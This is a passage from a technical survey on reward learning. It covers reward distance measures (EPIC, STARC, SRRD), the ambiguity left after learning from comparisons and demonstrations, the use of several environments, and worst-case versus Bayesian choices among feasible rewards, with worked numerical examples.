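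Skalse and colleagues compared 223 distance measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC version that measured size and distance in the same way. Summing absolute differences instead of squared ones raised the STARC correlation to 0.873. The choice of norm mattered more for EPIC's standard form, whose correlation fell to 0.052 with one combination of norms.

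STARC is harder to estimate in large environments. In a continuous arm task, the estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 for a shaped version, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite. The order is right, but the first figure should have been 0. The researchers suggest sampling noise inflated it. Such estimates can rank candidate rewards but can't show that the best one is good enough.

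### When the data cover few steps

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, examine data sets that contain only a small part of the possible combinations of states. A 10 × 10 grid has 10,000 ordered pairs of squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves. With such data, EPIC's averages depend on rewards for steps that are missing from the data set.

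Missing steps also interfere with the removal of shaping. The average potential cancels in EPIC only if S and S′ have the same distribution. If they don't, a residue of

γE[Φ(S)] − γE[Φ(S′)]

remains in the standard form. In a small sample, the missing steps can make this residue differ from one step to the next, which lowers the correlation between equivalent rewards.

Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) adds further averages to the standard form to allow for these differences. They report that in tests ranging from grid worlds to the video game StarCraft II, rewards inferred from the same agent were more similar under SRRD than under earlier measures, and rewards from different agents were less similar. This is useful for classifying agents, but it isn't direct evidence about regret.

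Nyanhongo and colleagues object that STARC metrics based on value functions need a computationally intensive iterative calculation, which partly defeats the purpose of avoiding policy training. Skalse and colleagues consider their metrics easy to compute, since they can use any fixed policy and don't have to find the best one. The amount of computation probably matters most when someone wants to compare many reward functions in a large environment.

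### Comparing with what?

All these distances need a second reward function. In experiments, that is the true one, but an engineer who already had the true reward wouldn't need to learn it from comparisons. Gleave and colleagues suggest using a trusted substitute, such as a reward model trained on a much larger set of human answers. EPIC satisfies the triangle inequality, so

D(learned, true) ≤ D(learned, substitute) + D(substitute, true)

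If the substitute is within 0.10 of the true reward, a learned reward that is 0.05 from the substitute is at most 0.15 from the true reward. But the 0.10 bound needs separate evidence, because comparing the learned reward with the substitute can't establish it.

They also suggest training several reward models with different methods or data and looking for clusters, on the grounds that models that agree are more likely to be right. This helps if the models' errors are independent. But if the large boxes are red in every data set, all the models may wrongly agree on colour.

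Disagreement between learned rewards gives firmer information than agreement. If two learned rewards are 0.4 apart, the triangle inequality implies that at least one of them is 0.2 or more from the true reward, even though nobody knows the true reward. The engineer can then find the steps where the two models differ most and ask people about those.

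## What reduces the ambiguity, and how should one act on what remains?

Asking people about the steps where two learned rewards disagree helps only if the two rewards predict different answers. More generally, any remedy for ambiguity adds information if it would have given a different result had another reward in the feasible set been the true one. Otherwise, it only picks a reward from that set by convention.

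### Conventions and assumptions

When all clips are equally long, setting the average reward to zero is a convention, because the result is the same whatever constant is added to the labellers' reward. Fixing the scale is also a convention if the labellers' noise level is unknown.

Some conventions are hard to spot. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that many methods for learning from demonstrations in effect give every state the same future value, as if the demonstrator looked only one step ahead. If a demonstrator in the two-route task goes right 71% of the time, such a method would assign a reward of log 0.71 = −0.34 to going right and log 0.29 = −1.24 to going left. This puts the whole advantage of 0.9 on the first step, although the routes differ in their final steps. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) list many other rules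 for picking one reward from the feasible set in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and note that none of them is guaranteed to pick the true one.

Giving zero reward after a run ends is also only a convention, unless labellers compare clips that end early, as in the earlier fix for constant shifts.

An engineer can also assume that the reward depends only on certain features. *Learning True Objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for demonstrations, this leaves only the rewards that fit the data and can be expressed with those features. The same reasoning applies to comparisons. If an engineer assumes that both first steps in the two-route task have a reward of 0, they would conclude from comparing the routes that the final step from B is worth 1 more than the final step from A. But if the first step on the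 left actually has a reward of −0.45, the difference is 1.5. Both versions fit the answers perfectly, so the engineer can't tell from the data that the assumption is wrong.

### Combining two kinds of data

Skalse and colleagues call two data sources incomparable if each can separate some pair of rewards that the other can't.

**Theorem 4.1.** If two data sources are incomparable, the two together are strictly less ambiguous than either one alone.

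Adding a source never removes information, and here each source distinguishes at least one pair of reward functions that the other does not.

For example, an engineer could collect comparisons of both complete runs and short clips in a grid world where each step gives a reward of −1. Comparisons of complete runs leave about one number per state undetermined. Comparisons of equal-length clips without early endings leave only a constant shift undetermined, so they can't separate −1 per step from +1, but comparing complete runs of different lengths can. With γ = 0.9, a run that reaches the goal in three steps has a return 1.4 higher than a run that takes five, so a Bradley-Terry labeller prefers the shorter run 80% of the time. At +1 per step, the labeller would prefer it 20% of the time. Together, the two kinds of comparison determine the reward for every step that can occur.

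Adding demonstrations to comparisons is often less useful. The results of Skalse and colleagues imply that unlimited Bradley-Terry comparisons of complete runs resolve any ambiguity that demonstrations from an agent with an entropy bonus could resolve in the same environment. Demonstrations may still help when comparisons are scarce.

Demonstrations also help when comparisons are noiseless. In the gamble with a loss of 10, a noiseless labeller ranks the outcomes the same way whether a win is worth 11 or 9. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, a demonstrator would gamble 62% of the time in the first case and 38% in the second. These choices reveal the gamble's average value but not the values of its separate outcomes. A win worth 1 and a loss worth 0 would also produce the 62% rate. The labeller's ranking rules out those values because it places a loss below the safe action.

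Skalse and colleagues warn that most data sources seem to have similar ambiguities in a fixed environment, and suggest collecting data in several environments. (Labellers' reasons and "incomparable" answers, which earlier sections covered, are further sources.)

### Demonstrations in two environments

The main results about several environments are for demonstrations. Cao and colleagues assume that we know the demonstrator's policy π exactly, and that it maximises return plus an entropy bonus with a known weight λ. They prove that for any function v of states, exactly one reward function makes π optimal and gives each state s the value v(s):

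R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

Since v can take any value in each state, a task with n states leaves n numbers undetermined. We can't tell whether the demonstrator takes an action for its immediate reward or for what comes later.

A second demonstrator with the same reward but a different discount rate can separate the two. In the two-route task, let x be how much more the first step earns on the right than on the left, and y the same difference for the final step. With λ = 1, a demonstrator with γ = 0.9 goes right 71% of the time and one with γ = 0.5 does so 62% of the time. These percentages correspond to gaps in return of 0.9 and 0.5, so

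x + 0.9y = 0.9

x + 0.5y = 0.5

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is correct. The shaped reward from earlier has x = −13.5 and y = 16, so it satisfies the first equation but not the second.

The general condition covers changes in the discount rate, the dynamics or both. Cao and colleagues consider all pairs of functions v₁ and v₂ that satisfy

v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)]

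for every state and action, where E₁ and E₂ are averages under the two environments' dynamics. If at least one of the two functions is constant in every such pair, the environments are "value-distinguishing".

**Theorem 2.** If two environments are value-distinguishing, the policies of demonstrators who share a reward function determine it up to an added constant.

*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same new reward in both.

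Rolland and colleagues turn this into a computer check based on the rank of a matrix (the number of independent rows). If only the discount rate differs, each row of the matrix is the difference between the next-state probabilities of two actions, and the rank must be one less than the number of states. The two-route task has four states, counting the end, so the rank would have to be 3, but it is only 1 because the choice of action matters only at the start. We learned the differences x and y from the two discount rates, but we could still add one constant to the rewards for both first steps and another to the rewards for both final steps.

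The environments must also differ enough for the estimates to be accurate, as Cao and colleagues note. With 10,000 choices from each demonstrator, the standard error of each gap is about 0.02. The standard error of y is then about 0.08 with discount rates of 0.9 and 0.5, but about 3 with rates of 0.9 and 0.89, which makes the estimate useless when the true value is 1.

A deadline can serve the same purpose as a second environment. Just before the deadline, the demonstrator chooses by immediate reward alone because there are no later rewards to consider. Shehab and colleagues found that demonstrations on a 5 × 5 grid with a deadline of 15 steps determine the reward up to a constant. When they removed the option to stay in the same square, the demonstrations no longer determined the reward this way, which resembles the chessboard pattern that comparing even-length clips failed to detect.

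Some rewards remain hidden however many environments we use. Rolland and colleagues prove this for tasks with a variable, such as the weather, that changes independently of everything else. A demonstrator who loves sunshine can do nothing to get more of it, so their actions never reveal this preference.

### What carries over to comparisons

Comparisons can reveal a preference for sunshine, because a labeller can compare a sunny run with a rainy one. In this respect, one environment with comparisons can be better than any number of environments with demonstrations.

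The argument about discount rates also applies to comparisons. Bradley-Terry labellers comparing the two routes would prefer the right one 71% of the time at the first rate and 62% at the second, which leads to the same equations. This is hard to use in practice because an engineer can't set a labeller's discount rate and may not know it.

Changing the dynamics reduces the ambiguity less than the theorems suggest. Cao and colleagues and Rolland and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action. If the reward can also depend on the next state, the same shaping can go undetected in two environments with different dynamics, because the shaping formula contains the discount rate but not the dynamics. This applies to demonstrations and to comparisons of complete runs.

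If the reward really does ignore the next state, swapping the controls in the two-route task is informative. Steering right now leads to A, so comparisons give

x − 0.9y = −0.9

Together with the original equation, this again gives x = 0 and y = 1. If the reward can depend on the next state, steering right to A is a new step with its own unknown reward, so the new equation doesn't constrain the rewards of the old steps.

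When labellers compare complete runs, changing where the runs start or end seems more useful. Suppose they also compare runs in the earlier version of the task, where a pit at A ends the run. Under the true reward, the left route returns 0 and the right route returns 1.8, so labellers prefer the right route 86% of the time. If the shaped reward were correct, the left route would return 9 and they would almost always prefer it. Their answers therefore rule out the shaped reward.

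### Choosing where to ask

If an engineer can easily vary the environment but demonstrations are hard to collect, it makes sense to choose the most informative environments. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In each round, the algorithm picks one environment from a fixed list and receives m demonstrations in it. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the demonstrator maximizes this reward plus an entropy bonus of known weight.

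For each environment, the algorithm calculates how much the best policy would change if each part of the reward changed slightly. If changing some part wouldn't affect the policy, demonstrations in that environment provide no information about that part. The algorithm therefore picks the environment whose best policy depends most on the parts that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. This calculation needs a rough estimate of the reward, so the algorithm starts with a warm-up phase that takes each environment in turn.

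After n rounds, with high probability, the learned reward's policy falls short of the best by at most about

d⋆ · d / (n·m)

in every environment on the list, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here d is the number of independent parts of the reward that the listed environments can reveal, and d⋆ reflects how noisy the demonstrations are. The guarantee requires the warm-up to take no more than half the rounds, and m not to be too large. The length of the list affects only the warm-up. By contrast, the corresponding bound for simply taking environments in turn has the length of the list in place of d. With 100 environments that reveal 10 independent parts, that bound is ten times larger.

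The guarantee also covers environments not on the list, but with an additional error that no number of demonstrations can remove. This error comes from parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but that none of the listed environments can reveal.

Villin and colleagues tested the method with simulated demonstrators. On a list of 100 random mazes, choosing actively from the start performed as well with 20 demonstrations as taking turns did with 100. The algorithm often picked mazes in which every goal was blocked. A demonstrator there moves at random, which shows that all the reachable squares are equally good.

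In another test, the algorithm learned from ten randomly generated environments that differed from one another to varying degrees. The largest shortfall across 1,000 new environments was 0.13 with active choice, 0.20 with taking turns and 0.24 with a single environment. The guarantee requires a warm-up, but active choice did best without one both here and in the mazes, so the requirement seems stricter than necessary. All the test environments were small.

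These guarantees don't cover comparisons. An engineer could still use the same principle by looking for the environment and pair of runs for which the labeller's predicted answer varies most across the remaining candidate rewards.

### Minimising the worst loss

Eventually the engineer has to act despite the remaining ambiguity. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) treat each piece of feedback as a constraint that narrows the set of feasible rewards. An application consists of a set of possible choices and a loss L(r,x), which measures how bad it is to choose x if r is the true reward. If the choice is a policy, for example, the loss is how far it falls short of the best policy under r.

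They say that most existing methods take an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and act as if it were the true one. They propose choosing the x with the smallest worst-case loss instead:

minimise over x the maximum of L(r,x) over all feasible r

This minimum is called the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for the application. It extends Skalse and colleagues' condition, which shows whether ambiguity can do harm but not how much.

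Suppose a noiseless labeller has ranked five outcomes from best to worst as large win, small win, safe, small loss and large loss. Two candidate rewards remain. R₁ assigns these outcomes 30, 16, 0, −2 and −10, and R₂ assigns them 10, 2, 0, −8 and −26. The agent can take a large gamble, a small gamble or the safe action, and each gamble is equally likely to end in a win or a loss.

| Action | Average under R₁ | Average under R₂ | Loss if R₁ is true | Loss if R₂ is true | Worst loss |
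|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gamble | 10 | −8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Small gamble | 7 | −3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The small gamble has the smallest worst-case loss, so the uninformativeness is 3. Choosing at random between actions can't reduce it. Picking one of the two rewards and optimising it would never lead to the small gamble, because it isn't the best action under either reward.

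The same feedback can be more informative for one application than for another. On the two-step path from the first section, suppose that each reward lies between 0 and 1 and that comparisons have shown that the two rewards sum to 1. The uninformativeness for planning is 0 because the agent has no choices to make. For estimating the first step's reward it is 0.5, because the best guess is 0.5 and the truth could be 0 or 1. If an engineer adds the exit worth 0.5 at the middle state, the uninformativeness for planning rises to 0.25. The agent limits its worst-case loss to this amount by taking the exit half the time.

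### The Rob-ReL algorithm

The minimisation can be hard, and Lazzati and Metelli don't expect one simple algorithm to handle every case. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much better one given policy is than another under the unknown reward. It accepts near-optimal demonstrations and noiseless comparisons of trajectories or whole policies, possibly from several environments.

Each reward in the feasible set gives a difference in expected return between the two policies. Rob-ReL searches for the largest difference, M, and the smallest, m, and returns their midpoint, (M + m)/2. The true difference is at most (M − m)/2 from this midpoint, and this bound is called the uninformativeness.

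To find m, the algorithm repeatedly adjusts the reward to reduce the difference and raises the penalty on each constraint the reward violates. It finds M the same way, except that it adjusts the reward to increase the difference. Both problems are convex, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with high probability, the error is at most the uninformativeness plus a chosen tolerance ε. The numbers of sample runs and computation steps required grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. But the bound on sample runs grows with the fifth power of the run length, so doubling the length multiplies it by at least 32. The proof also requires some reward to satisfy every constraint by a positive margin. Real labellers sometimes contradict themselves, and then there may be no reward that satisfies all the constraints.

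In the Rob-ReL experiment, a simulated person called Alice values the items on a three-lane road at 0.7 for a ball, 0.1 for a square and 0.2 for a triangle. The task is to estimate how much better off she is if an agent always steers right instead of left. The true difference is 0.39. Rob-ReL receives one demonstration, two policy comparisons and three trajectory comparisons.

The feasible differences ranged from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm returned the midpoint, 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. Its actual error was 0.19. An arbitrary feasible reward could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. However, the range includes both positive and negative numbers, so the feedback didn't establish which policy Alice prefers. The algorithm also had exact information about the policies and dynamics, so the experiment doesn't test how well it works with limited data.

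### When the worst case is too cautious

Worst-case choice ignores how plausible each reward is. If R₁ is 95% likely in the example with gambles, the large gamble has an expected loss of only 0.4, but the worst-case rule still picks the small gamble and loses 3. Implausible rewards can have even more influence. If we added a third reward with the same ranking, under which both gambles lose 100 on average, the worst-case rule would choose the safe option about 91% of the time, even if almost nobody believed in that reward.

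The Bayesian alternative is to give each feasible reward a probability and minimise the expected loss. With only R₁ and R₂, the small gamble is best if the probability of R₁ is between 30% and 62.5%. The large gamble is best above that range, and the safe action is best below it. Lazzati and Metelli chose the worst-case rule because they assume no such probabilities are available.

Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. If two rewards predict the same answers, every answer changes their probabilities by the same factor. Someone who starts with equal probabilities for R₁ and R₂ will still have equal probabilities after a million noiseless rankings. When the data can't distinguish the rewards, the choice of action therefore depends on the initial probabilities. Under the worst-case rule, this lack of evidence at least shows up as a large uninformativeness.

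Both rules also depend on the scale of the candidate rewards. To minimise expected loss, an agent can optimise the probability-weighted average of the rewards. With equal probabilities, the average of R₁ and R₂ is 1 for the large gamble, 2 for the small one and 0 for the safe action. Multiplying R₂ by 10 doesn't change which action is best under R₂, but it changes the averages to −35, −11.5 and 0, so the agent switches from the small gamble to the safe action. Under the worst-case rule, the agent would also shift strongly towards the safe action. The scale can be fixed arbitrarily when the agent optimises a single reward, but it has to be chosen deliberately when several rewards are weighed against each other.

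Probabilities also help in choosing the next question. Suppose that R₁ and R₂ are equally likely, and that labellers judge gambles by their average reward, with Bradley-Terry noise. Asking whether a small win is better than the safe outcome reduces the expected loss only from 3 to 2.8, because the labeller would say yes almost always under R₁ and 88% of the time under R₂. Asking whether the small gamble is better than the safe action reduces it to about 0.2, because the labeller would say yes 99.9% of the time under R₁ and only 5% under R₂.

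Villin and colleagues cite earlier methods that choose environments or demonstrations by expected information gain. Information gain is only a proxy for what the engineer needs. If two rewards have the same best action, a question that tells them apart is informative, but its answer can't improve the agent's choice.
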